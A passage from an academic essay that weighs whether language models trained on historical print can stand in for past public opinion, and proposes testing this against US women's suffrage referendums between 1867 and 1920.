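Neuman and Coleman agree with Poibeau on the boldest claims. They state plainly that a model's output is not evidence of how common a view was in a population. They sometimes write more loosely, as when they call the models mirrors of "collective human cognition", and Poibeau's ladder is a good corrective to phrases like that. The sharper disagreement is with Varnum and his colleagues, who hoped in 2024 to reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings a model was trained on.

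The remaining disagreement between Poibeau and the condensate view is mostly about how well surviving texts represent public argument. Poibeau emphasises how much the archive has lost, while Neuman and Coleman emphasise how much of that argument it still contains. For New York in 1915 both are partly right. The main arguments for and against suffrage appear in the *Times*, *The Remonstrance* and *Forverts*, so a model trained on only some of these publications would probably learn most of the arguments. But its output would be a much poorer guide to who found which argument convincing.

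Neuman and Coleman's standard, that two rankings should agree, also suggests a better test than two referendums in one state. By Ballotpedia's count, American men voted on women's suffrage 54 times in 30 states between 1867 and August 1920, and approved it 15 times. Oregon and South Dakota each needed at least six attempts to pass it. For each vote, a researcher could train a model on texts printed in that state beforehand and measure how favourable the model was to suffrage, then check whether ranking the votes by that measure matched ranking them by share of yes votes. Predicting only which measures passed would be too easy a test, because always predicting defeat would be right 72% of the time.

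If the rankings agreed closely, print would be a fair guide to the opinions of voting men, at least on this subject. The test would still leave out women. For them, historians have petitions with no count of those who refused to sign, and an 1895 vote in which most women did not take part.
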